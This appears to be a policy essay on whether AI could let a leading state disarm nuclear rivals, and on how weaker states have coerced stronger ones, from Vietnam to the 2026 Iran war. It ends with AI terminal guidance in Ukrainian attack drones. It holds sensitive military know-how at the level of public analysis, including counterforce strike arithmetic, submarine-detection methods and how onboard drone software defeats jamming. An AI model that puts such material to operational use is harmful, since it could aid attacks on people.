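Firing twice at each launcher works only if the misses are unrelated, such as when a fuse fails. If the second weapon also had an independent 95% chance of success, the two together would succeed 99.75% of the time, and the chance of destroying every launcher would rise to 95%. But if the first weapon missed because the launcher had already driven away, a second one aimed at the same spot will miss too.

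Failures can also be linked across launchers. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that the attacker's tracking system works against every launcher and a 5% chance that it works against none, perhaps because the defender has found a way to fool it. The attacker still has a 95% chance of destroying any given launcher, but it also has a 95% chance of destroying all 20 and a 5% chance of destroying none.

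Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If there is a 3% chance of a shared failure and the other misses are independent, the attacker destroys everything about 64% of the time. Shared failures make a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. They also give the defender a reason to own several kinds of weapon, since a method that finds every truck won't find a submarine.

The attacker would also have to know these probabilities in advance. It can test a missile, but it can't rehearse finding every enemy submarine and launcher at once. Rehearsing an attack on the enemy's command network might look like the start of a war. A president given an estimate of 99% would therefore have no good way to check that the true figure isn't 80%.

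### What AI could do to submarines

Most of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons is over whether a leading state could be nearly certain of destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think second-strike capability will probably survive, and they regard it as the main check on a state with a large AI lead. They made their case first in Foreign Affairs and then at length in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

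On the other side, Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a leading state could break deterrence by the mid-2030s. Choussat takes a position in between, and doubts in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* that a disarming strike would work by itself.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy in a first strike. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

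AI might help find submarines by combining weak clues, such as sonar recordings, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* concedes that no single detection method would be enough. A magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, so it is eight times weaker at twice the range. Satellite lasers could detect a submarine down to about 200 meters, but not through cloud or ice. Wakes are easiest to see when a submarine is shallow or moving fast. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else had found it, but the long-range ones are noisy.

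Pimpale thinks that all of these together, with AI doing most of the engineering, could reveal enough submarines within two to four years. There is a precedent from the mid-1980s, when the commander of the US Pacific Fleet was confident he knew where the Soviet missile submarines were. But Soviet submarines were louder then, and at first they had to pass through narrow waters that the Americans had lined with microphones.

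Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such windows can open, but point out that even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. They cite a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, which concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least 20 years. A navy can add decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its submarines in defended waters near home. But for Russia and China, those waters are often shallow, which makes wakes easier to see.

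A small fleet is more vulnerable. France and Britain often have only one missile submarine each at sea. To disarm either country's fleet at sea, an attacker would then have to destroy only that submarine, but would still have to find it in the deep ocean.

### Mobile missiles and command systems

Mobile missiles should be easier to find than submarines, and finding them is the task Maven-like software is best at. Unclassified studies usually assume that the attacker finds the rough area and then covers it with nuclear explosions, so a smaller search area requires fewer warheads. A 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which Pimpale discusses, estimated that a strike on Russia would take 2,890 warheads, while China has about 600 in total.

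Pimpale argues that mobility may hardly matter, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile missiles in garrisons at known locations, where a surprise attack could hit them as easily as a building. The two countries could respond by keeping some launchers on the move at all times, which costs little but makes accidents and theft more likely. A surprise attack would also take months to prepare, and if the plan leaked even once, every launcher could leave its garrison.

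An attacker could instead target the people and networks that give the launch order. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast can reach inland targets in about ten minutes, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to understand the warning and respond. Cyber attacks could add to the confusion. Winter-Levy considers this the most likely way for AI to make a difference and the hardest to assess from outside.

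But nuclear states have planned for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and Russia has a system, Perimeter, that can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Pimpale agrees that killing the leadership would only delay retaliation, by perhaps ten minutes, and Choussat thinks the delay would be minutes or hours at most. Since all of them agree that attacks on command systems mostly delay retaliation, the dispute is over whether the attacker could destroy the remaining weapons in that time or shoot them down after launch.

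### Whether missile defense could catch the survivors

Missile defense would make an attacker much more likely to escape retaliation. Suppose a first strike has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and each launcher carries one missile. The attacker would have a 36% chance of escaping unharmed without missile defense, and a 90% chance with a defense that stopped 90% of the surviving missiles. Pimpale therefore treats defense as the part of the strategy that makes the rest viable.

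The United States is far from being able to stop a large missile attack. It has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it would stop each one about 96% of the time, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, or sooner if it also fired at decoys.

Pimpale's solution is about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. Choussat says it would take more than 1,600 space interceptors to reliably stop a single Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel long-range missile. At that rate, 100,000 would stop about 60 missiles launched together from one place, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. That would be plenty against North Korea, but probably not enough against Russia or China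 unless a first strike had already destroyed most of their missiles.

The system would also have to become much cheaper. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale predicts in the same article that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

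Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where production makes up 31 to 51% of spending and the rest goes to research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. He argues that parts would get cheaper too, since a device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 even though its components cost a few thousand. Mass production would also help. But then much of the saving would have to come from factories, where he admits that AI's effect is least certain.

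### Whose argument needs a fast build-up

Pimpale's argument depends heavily on the leading state having huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors two to five years after it gains a sufficient lead in AI. He doesn't assume superintelligence. He expected AI to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. That forecast already looks too cautious, because by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI this capable arrives early, factories and launch sites become the bottleneck.

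A build-up that size would be hard to hide, which supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument. A rival that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit would have years to respond. Pimpale counters that designing and building new submarines would take five to seven years even with AI's help, too slow to keep up with new sensors. That is true, but the rival could respond without new submarines by sending more of its existing ones to sea, building decoys, or putting more warheads on its missiles.

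His more worrying suggestion is that the leader could disguise the build-up, for example by adding radar to communications satellites such as Starlink. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have a similar concern about software. If AI suddenly made much better use of data that American satellites and sensors already collect, other states might not notice, because this would need hardly any new hardware. This possibility is the biggest weakness in their argument, because the defender has to know when to adapt.

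Choussat argues against a quick strike on similar grounds. A missile shield would take at least three years to build even on the US government's optimistic schedule, and a rival could add warheads or sabotage the shield in that time. But Choussat also predicts that nuclear states without AI will eventually lose. That prediction depends on an even larger build-up, with automated factories growing until the leader's economy dwarfs everyone else's, though this build-up doesn't have to happen before the rival notices.

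Some of this could be tested without starting a war. The US Navy could have an AI system try to track American submarines whose positions it already knows. If the system found nearly all of them for months, even when their crews used decoys, that would seriously weaken Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument. Pimpale's argument would need a new physical means of detecting submarines if the system kept losing them. The Army could run the same test with trucks hidden in a large training area. The results would probably stay secret, but other governments might learn something from whether the United States changed how it operates its submarines.

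States may also act before anyone knows whether a leading state could destroy their weapons first. The article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both AI progress and beliefs about it affect the nuclear risks countries will take. A government that feared a disarming strike might let junior officers launch without orders from the capital, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. Either policy would make its arsenal harder to eliminate and an accidental war more likely.

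### Pressure too small to retaliate against

A leading state might get most of what it wanted without attacking an arsenal, by making a series of demands that were each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Choussat imagines the United States using AI to build an overwhelming conventional advantage around Taiwan, while propaganda persuades China's elite that they could not win a war there. At the same time, AI-run sabotage could slow a rival's industry through acts that are each minor and deniable.

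This strategy exploits the fact that nuclear threats are hard to believe when the stakes are small. It is risky because nobody knows how much the other side will tolerate. Leaders sometimes put up with a great deal and sometimes react violently to a minor insult. Choussat thinks the leading state would need AI that could predict or manipulate the other side's decisions, and expects that officials with good AI advisers would be hard to manipulate.

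The evidence from past pressure on nuclear states is mixed. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still can't make it give up things it cares about. Choussat points to the Soviet Union, whose vast nuclear arsenal deterred an invasion but didn't prevent its collapse, which was partly due to the cost of competing with a richer rival. The two cases are compatible if nuclear weapons protect a government against demands and attacks but do much less against slow decline.

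### Large arsenals, small ones, and none

China and Russia would be the hardest to disarm. Even if an attacker destroyed 90% of China's roughly 600 warheads, about 60 would remain. Many scholars would call that a failure for the attacker, since 60 warheads could still devastate a country. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Even then, a leader would need a very strong reason to accept losing two cities.

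Choussat thinks the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a larger arsenal than China but almost no AI industry, so Choussat expects it to hold off an attack for some time while its economic influence dwindles. Nuclear weapons remain an equalizer against attack for both countries until someone builds the sensors and interceptors Pimpale describes.

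It is less clear whether the United States could disarm North Korea. Suppose North Korea had 20 long-range missiles on 20 launchers. If the United States had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher and used its existing interceptors against any remaining missiles, there would be about a 96% chance that none got through. If it destroyed only half the launchers, about what FDD thinks happened in Iran, the chance that at least one missile got through would be a third or more. These figures leave out decoys and the shorter-range missiles that could hit Seoul or Tokyo.

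The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea* notes that North Korea has far more mobile launchers than Iraq had, and that they could probably survive the opening days of a war. A one-in-three risk of losing an American city should deter nearly any attack, but a president who believed that North Korea was about to strike first might accept a 4% risk. So a small arsenal is an equalizer today, but better tracking would weaken this kind of equalizer first. North Korea could restore much of its protection with more launchers and decoys. But it also depends on China for food and coal, so Beijing can put pressure on it in ways that missiles can't deter.

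North Korea's conventional artillery, as well as its nuclear weapons, makes it hard to attack. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul. Much of that threat came from artillery within range of the city. Few other weak states have such a large enemy city so close to their border.

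A state with no nuclear weapons is much easier to disarm, because the attacker doesn't have to destroy every weapon. The United States could keep fighting while Iran was still firing a tenth as much as it had at first.

Drones are harder to destroy, but destroying them is less urgent. A workshop or a truck can hold dozens of them, and small ones don't need a launcher that a satellite could recognize. Even a much better version of Maven would probably miss thousands. But a leading state can leave thousands of drones intact if it is willing to accept the damage they would do.

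## Whether the damage changes what the stronger state does

A leading state that was willing to accept the damage at first may later decide its aims aren't worth it. Weaker sides have repeatedly persuaded stronger states to leave places they didn't badly need, but rarely to give up something they considered vital. The 2026 war with Iran falls in between. Iran's missiles, drones and mines did not deter the attack, but by closing the Strait of Hormuz they helped push the United States into a deal that met none of its stated war aims. The deal collapsed within three weeks of taking effect.

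### Unequal stakes

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with an army of about 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, it sent nearly 200,000 soldiers and lost. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that the decisive battle, Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3% of the French forces in Indochina. France could have raised more troops, as could the United States, which never had more than about a quarter of 1% of its population in Vietnam. The Vietnamese had no way to invade either country. They won by wearing down each country's "political capability to wage war", as Mack calls it.

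In Mack's account, this works because the two sides have different stakes. The weaker side is fighting off an occupation, so its war is total. The stronger side's survival isn't in danger, so its government has to weigh the war against other uses of its money and political capital. Dead soldiers and destroyed equipment matter only once they lead to indirect effects, such as a draft, higher taxes, inflation and bitter arguments at home. These build up over time, so the weaker side mainly has to avoid losing. North Vietnam and its allies suffered a military defeat in the Tet Offensive of 1968, but afterwards President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again and his government turned down the army's request for another 200,000 men.

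Damage won't make the stronger state back down if it cares enough about what is at stake. The Soviet Union crushed uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it feared losing its buffer against the West and seeing the revolt spread. A leading state that thought its permanent supremacy in AI was at stake would probably use force, as the Soviet Union did, rather than withdraw, as France did from Indochina.

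Long-range drones also complicate Mack's argument, which assumes that the weaker side can't attack the stronger side's homeland. A state that could hit American cities would have a new way to hurt the United States, but it would also give Americans the common threat they lacked during Vietnam. German bombing made British society more united in 1940, and a drone campaign against civilians could easily do the same in the United States.

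An authoritarian state that leads in AI might also back down. Most of the losers on Mack's list were democracies, but he doubted that authoritarian states were immune, because their elites also quarrel over a war's toll. Portugal, for example, was a dictatorship that had fought for over a decade to keep its African colonies when officers tired of those wars overthrew the government in April 1974. The governments that followed granted the colonies independence.

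### Mismatched strategies

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) accepts that strong states lose when politics at home turns against a war, but doubts that unequal stakes are the reason. Strong states often care a great deal about small wars. Britain convinced itself that its empire depended on defeating two small Boer republics in southern Africa, because it needed the sea route to India. Unequal stakes also can't explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on, or why weaker sides win more often than they used to.

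Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is based on strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by sending one army against another. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side does it by bombing or brutalizing civilians. If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger side wins fairly quickly. If they choose different ones, the war lasts longer than promised and the stronger side's public loses patience.

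To test this, Arreguín-Toft used wars from a standard database, Correlates of War, with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In Vietnam the ratio was about 50 to 1. Stronger sides won 76% of the wars in which the two sides' strategies matched, and weaker sides won 63% of those in which they differed. Wars with differing strategies also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years rather than 2.7.

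The win rates by period come from Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book. The last column comes from his 2001 article of the same title, which covers slightly fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so in some of the weaker side's "wins" it only survived. That definition is reasonable for studying equalizers, because a state that wants to be left alone may be happy with a stalemate.

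The small number of wars is more of a problem. With 43 wars in a period, changing the verdict on three of them moves the win rate by seven points, and later events do change verdicts. The book reports that stronger sides won 71.5% of 200 wars. It can reach that figure only by counting the American campaigns in Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003 as wins, although the Taliban were back in power in Kabul by 2021.

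Mismatched strategies also explain much less of the trend than Arreguín-Toft suggests. Suppose weaker sides had always won 24% of matched wars and 63% of mismatched ones. The growing share of mismatched wars would then have raised their overall win rate from 26% in the first period to 33% in the last. It actually rose from 12% to 51%. Something else must have changed too, perhaps nationalism or access to weapons.

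In a review of Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, Souva (2007) adds that a country's choice of strategy depends on geography, technology, leaders and the type of government, which can also affect who wins. For example, a mountainous country is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, but it would be hard to conquer whatever strategy it chose.

Souva also thinks the book does too little to rule out the spread of weapons as an explanation. Arreguín-Toft checked whether weaker sides received outside help, but weaker sides can often buy modern arms without such help. In the age of empire, European firms sold weapons around the world, even to countries their own governments disliked. The best-known statistics on how weaker sides win wars therefore provide very little evidence about whether cheap weapons contributed to those wins.

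### Five earlier campaigns

**Vietnam.** North Vietnam wanted American forces out and the South under its control. In the Paris agreement of January 1973, the United States agreed to leave while North Vietnamese troops stayed in the South, which fell two years later. About 58,000 Americans had died. Cheap weapons explain only part of the outcome, because the North also had fighter aircraft, tanks and surface-to-air missiles. Arreguín-Toft argues that American forces had beaten the North militarily by 1969, but that this took too long for the American public.

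The United States tried to coerce North Vietnam by bombing it from 1965 to 1968. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported that the destroyed targets had no military value. The North Vietnamese hated the bombing but never considered changing their aims because of it. This gives reason to doubt that drone strikes on cities would make a determined government back down.

The clearest success for a cheap weapon was in Lebanon. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut, and another killed 58 French soldiers minutes later. A group calling itself Islamic Jihad claimed responsibility and wanted the foreign troops out. President Ronald Reagan promised to keep the Marines there, then ordered them back to their ships in February 1984. But the United States gave up very little by leaving. The Marines were peacekeepers with a vague mission, many in Congress wanted them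 home, and the Lebanese army they were supporting was falling apart.

**Afghanistan.** The Afghan rebels wanted Soviet troops to leave and the communist government in Kabul to fall. The Soviet Union withdrew by February 1989, after losing about 15,000 soldiers. Mikhail Gorbachev had told colleagues in 1985 that he wanted to get out, and he also wanted better relations with the West and money for reform at home. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired American missile often credited with the withdrawal, first reached the battlefield in September 1986. It let rebels shoot down helicopters worth far more than the missile. The Kabul government outlasted the withdrawal by three years and fell only after Moscow's aid stopped.

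Roadside bombs, often made from old artillery shells, caused roughly half of American combat deaths in Iraq. The insurgents wanted the Americans to leave, but President George W. Bush sent nearly 30,000 more troops in 2007, just after his party lost control of Congress. The Pentagon also spent tens of billions of dollars on armored trucks. The United States agreed in 2008 to leave by the end of 2011, but violence had already fallen sharply and the elected Iraqi government was also insisting on a date. The Sunni insurgents who had planted many of the bombs never regained power.

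The Houthis said they would stop attacking ships in the Red Sea when Israel ended its war in Gaza. In March 2025 the United States began a bombing campaign that cost over $1 billion in less than two months, and the Houthis shot down several American drones worth about $30 million each. Oman brokered a truce on May 6 in which the United States stopped bombing and the Houthis stopped attacking American ships. Neither side got much from it, though Trump called it a Houthi surrender. The Houthis kept firing at Israel and sank two merchant ships in July, while the war in Gaza continued for another five months. Trump had other reasons to stop the bombing, since he was about to visit the Gulf and wanted a nuclear agreement with Iran.

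The pattern fits Mack's argument better than it fits the idea that cheap weapons are decisive. The stronger side did make real concessions, but it usually gave up a military presence abroad or a bombing campaign that it could end without endangering itself.

### The war with Iran, from February to December

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran fired at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. It also threatened and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and most traffic there stopped. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

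Trump demanded "unconditional surrender". The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) lists his more specific aims, which were to destroy Iran's nuclear weapons program, end its ability to strike its neighbors, stop it from supporting allied militants, and make it possible for Iranians to overthrow their leaders.

On March 19 the United States began an air campaign against Iranian boats and drones around the strait, but this didn't restore normal traffic. Pakistan then mediated a ceasefire, which began on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed on April 12, and the next day the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports, so each side was now obstructing the other's trade. On May 4 the Navy started escorting merchant ships through the strait. It sank seven Iranian boats but suspended the escorts after a day.

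In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum to end the war and reopen the strait. Oil prices fell at the news, although the deal left Iran's nuclear program for later talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*). The deal took effect on June 18. Tankers sailed again and the United States lifted its blockade. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to settle the nuclear question and set up a $300 billion reconstruction fund for Iran. Iran also got waivers from some financial sanctions and said it would direct traffic through the strait and issue permits, without charging fees during the 60 days.

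Fighting resumed on July 8. A week later the United States reimposed the blockade because of Iranian attacks on ships, and Iran struck countries that host American forces, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026).

Both sides have since looked for a way to de-escalate. In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) described the Trump administration as apparently ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping that Iran would later make concessions on its nuclear program. But Ben Ari's *Iran demands US blockade relief for Hormuz deal, considers European mine-clearing* (2026) reported that Washington might block any deal that gave Iran authority over shipping lanes or fees. By late September, neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. Negotiators in New York were exploring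 a first step in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026).

The United States and Iran had still not agreed by November 23, when ABC News described the talks as stalled. The blockade continued, Iran was still claiming attacks on ships, and the two sides were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Iran's foreign ministry said that the strait would be safe again if the United States lifted the blockade and sanctions and honored the June memorandum. On December 6, Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026) presented Washington's choice as continuing a costly war or accepting seven Iranian conditions. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so the article is evidence of Tehran's position rather than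 of who is winning.

### What closing the strait bought Iran

Iran's weapons failed as a deterrent. The United States attacked even though Iran had already fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in earlier fighting. The weapons also failed to protect Iran's leaders, its ports or much of its arms industry.

They worked much better in the strait, partly because Iran could deter shipping without sinking many ships. A voyage needs a willing owner, insurer and crew, and a few attacks or a credible rumor of mines can put any of them off. In November, after eight months of American operations around the strait, Iran's Revolutionary Guard was still claiming that two tankers had hit mines on "unauthorized routes". The United States could sink the boats, but it also had to convince shipping companies that no threat remained.

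Iran had lost its supreme leader less than four months before the June deal, but the closure then gave it something to trade. The Straits Times reports that Trump signed the deal with none of his objectives met, and that some Republicans in Congress wondered whether he had given up too much.

American military losses probably had little to do with it. CSIS estimates that the war cost the Pentagon about $40 billion and counts 13 American deaths. It also cites a Moody's estimate that the war will cost Americans $132 billion, or about $1,000 per household. Fuel alone accounts for about $40 billion of extra spending by the public. Voters could see the higher fuel prices, and midterm elections were less than five months away when Trump signed. This was the process Mack described, in which direct costs turn into political ones, except that the costs came mainly through the oil market rather than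 through American deaths.

But the United States had reasons to stop besides the strait. The war was already unpopular, and the country was running short of interceptors. Iran also had reason to stop, because the blockade was severely damaging its economy.

Iran's gains also look smaller after the collapse in July. The exchange under discussion in September would have ended a blockade that didn't exist before the war. If that were all Iran got, it would have used its strongest source of leverage to recover the trade it had in February, with its old leadership dead and about half of its missiles gone. Control over the strait, lasting sanctions relief or the $300 billion fund would be gains, but as of early December no agreement had given Iran any of them.

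Few other weak states could repeat even this much, because few lie beside a narrow passage that the world economy depends on, as Iran does. Bolivia, for example, could not have closed such a passage with the same drones and mines. A leading state could also make itself less vulnerable over time with stockpiles, pipelines and other sources of energy.

### Why Russia hasn't stopped

Ukraine has done far more damage to Russia than Iran did to the United States, but Russia is still fighting. Western governments estimate that Russia has suffered more than a million killed and wounded. It also restricted petrol exports in 2025 after Ukrainian strikes on its refineries caused shortages.

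The obvious difference is what each government thinks it has at stake. Vladimir Putin has written Crimea and four other occupied or partly occupied Ukrainian regions into Russia's constitution, and a visible defeat could threaten his rule. Trump could sign a disappointing deal with Iran and stay in office. Russia's government also controls the press and jails its critics, so damage leads to political pressure more slowly, though Portugal's experience suggests that pressure might still come from the army or the elite.

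Russia has yielded in narrower ways, such as moving most of its surviving Black Sea warships out of Crimea. In March 2025 it agreed to a 30-day halt in attacks on energy facilities, but each side then accused the other of breaking it. Strikes on Russian refineries may have made the halt more attractive, but pressure from Trump did too.

The naval retreat is the more useful example. Russia moved its ships because they could no longer do their job in those waters, not because Ukraine had made the war too painful. Arreguín-Toft cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who found a similar pattern in air power. Bombing an enemy's forces tends to coerce it, while bombing what its population values generally fails. Cheap weapons have been more reliable for denial than for punishment, and Hormuz is a partial exception because the United States could accept backing down.

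### If machines did the fighting

A leading state might use its AI to take most of its soldiers out of danger. Most of the aircraft the United States lost in the Iran war were drones, which CSIS observes the country is much more willing to risk than crewed aircraft. If ground vehicles, warships and supply convoys also operated without crews, a truck bomb or roadside bomb might destroy a few million dollars' worth of robots and kill nobody.

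Replacing soldiers with robots would weaken several parts of Mack's mechanism. Fewer families would lose someone, and the government could send a much larger force without a draft. Mack also describes how morale collapsed among American soldiers in Vietnam, with mutinies, desertion and murders of officers, and says some senior commanders wanted to withdraw before the army fell apart. Robots have no morale to lose, and they couldn't overthrow the government the way Portugal's officers did unless someone else gained control of them.

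Losing uncrewed aircraft already seems to provoke weaker reactions than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth over $100 million. Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Having no pilot on board made it easier to avoid a war in this case, but it could also make a war easier to continue. The CIA carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan over more than a decade, and they never caused nearly as much domestic opposition as the Vietnam War.

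The gain in political support for a government is harder to estimate. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 points each time casualties grew tenfold. If that relationship held elsewhere, cutting casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 would preserve about 15 points of support, and a further cut to 100 would preserve another 15. Later researchers have found that support also depends on whether the public expects success, so an automated war that was making no progress could still become unpopular.

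The last years of the American war in Afghanistan suggest what a war with few casualties might look like. From 2015 to 2020, the United States lost roughly 10 to 25 service members a year there. It stayed for more than six years at that level, much longer than it stayed in Lebanon after losing 241 in one morning. Low casualties gave it more time but did not make its aims easier to achieve. It still left in 2021, and the Taliban took over.

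Automation might even create new political problems. Arreguín-Toft argues that the public in a strong state expects a quick victory because the state's advantage is so large. If that state had the world's best AI and an army of robots, the public would expect an even quicker one. Voters might ask what had gone wrong if the war lasted a year, even if nobody on their side had died.

Automated forces would offer much less protection against the kind of pressure Iran used. Thirteen American deaths were already very few, and preventing them would not have got tankers moving again. A state facing robots would have good reason to attack shipping, energy, allies or the leader's data centers instead of the leader's forces. Automation would therefore probably make an attack like the one in Beirut much less effective, but disrupting shipping through Hormuz would still mostly work, at least until machines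 could also clear mines and guard ships well enough to satisfy insurers.

Survey experiments could test part of this fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe the same war to several thousand people, varying the number of soldiers killed, the number of machines lost and the price of fuel, and ask whether their country should withdraw. If higher fuel prices reduced support for the war just as much when nobody died, the effect of economic pressure wouldn't depend on casualties. Respondents don't have to pay for the fuel, however, so real wars would provide better evidence.

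The terms of any agreement over Hormuz will be one such test. If Washington now accepted Iranian control of the strait or lifted sanctions it refused to lift before the war, economic damage would be the most likely reason, because American deaths have been low and the midterm elections are over. If Iran only reopened the strait in return for an end to the blockade, that would be much weaker evidence that the damage had changed American policy. If the United States kept up the blockade until Iran both reopened the strait and limited its nuclear program, that would suggest a strong state can outlast this kind of pressure when few of its own people are dying.

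## How much AI a weaker state needs, and whether it can get it

The truck bombs, mines and missiles that have so far hurt stronger states used little or no AI. Attack drones now use some, mainly because jamming has made them hard to fly by radio. But the AI in a cheap drone is a small program on a chip that anyone can buy, and a state several years behind the leaders can make it work. Motors, batteries and trained crews are harder to get, as is the computing power for more ambitious uses of AI, such as designing new weapons.

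### What the software does

A drone's software may recognize targets, navigate without satellite signals, or steer the final approach. To recognize targets, a neural network trained on labeled pictures marks anything in the camera's view that looks like a tank or a truck. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about 1 km. Many cheap drones do without it, since the pilot can find the target and mark it on a screen.

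To navigate without satellite signals, a drone compares its camera images with satellite pictures that its crew loaded before takeoff. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide along the border, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints.

In terminal guidance, onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight without the pilot's signal. The signal often fails there because hills block it as the drone descends, or a portable jammer covers everything within 200 to 300 meters of a valuable vehicle. If the software takes control 500 meters from the target, such a jammer is nearly useless. Terminal guidance also removes the effect of signal delays, which can reach two to three seconds, long enough for a truck at 60 km/h to move 33 to 50 meters.

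The best-known example is TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It combines a camera with a small computer board and fits on the front of a standard first-person-view drone. When the pilot sees a target, they flip a switch that puts a red square around it and hands control to the module. One algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.

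Reported prices for TFL-1 vary widely. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a 2026 essay from the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative, gives $150 to $620, while CSIS gives $50 to $100. The lower range fits the other evidence better. A complete drone with TFL-1 cost 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450 at the time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). The company says its modules add 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone, which would be $40 to $75, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). The $620 may refer to a more elaborate version, since it exceeds the price of the whole drone.

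### How much it helps

Most small attack drones without such software hit their targets 10–15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Each hit costs about $2,700 with $400 drones that hit 15% of the time, compared with $600 for $450 drones that hit 75% of the time.

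These figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial. The maker of TFL-1 claims two to four times as many hits, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit, but ten launches are too few to distinguish an 80% hit rate from a 99% one.

The 70 to 80% figure may also exclude drones lost on the way, which terminal guidance can't save. Suppose half of all drones never get within sight of a target, and the module raises the success rate of the final approach from 30% to 80%. The overall hit rate would then rise from 15% to 40%, which is still a large improvement and within the range the company claims.

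Armies short of good pilots gain the most from drones with AI features, because soldiers can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 had AI features. By July 2026 its factories were fitting The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month, according to DroneXL (2026).

An army can also avoid jamming without using AI, by controlling its drones through fiber-optic cable. But the cable is heavy and can tangle, and shortages have made it expensive.

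### What small models can and can't do

The models in these drones are tiny compared with the ones behind chatbots. Ukrainian developers train them on small sets of pictures, run them on cheap chips, and build on free software such as the autopilot ArduPilot. One of The Fourth Law's modules uses a Raspberry Pi 5, a popular hobby computer, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

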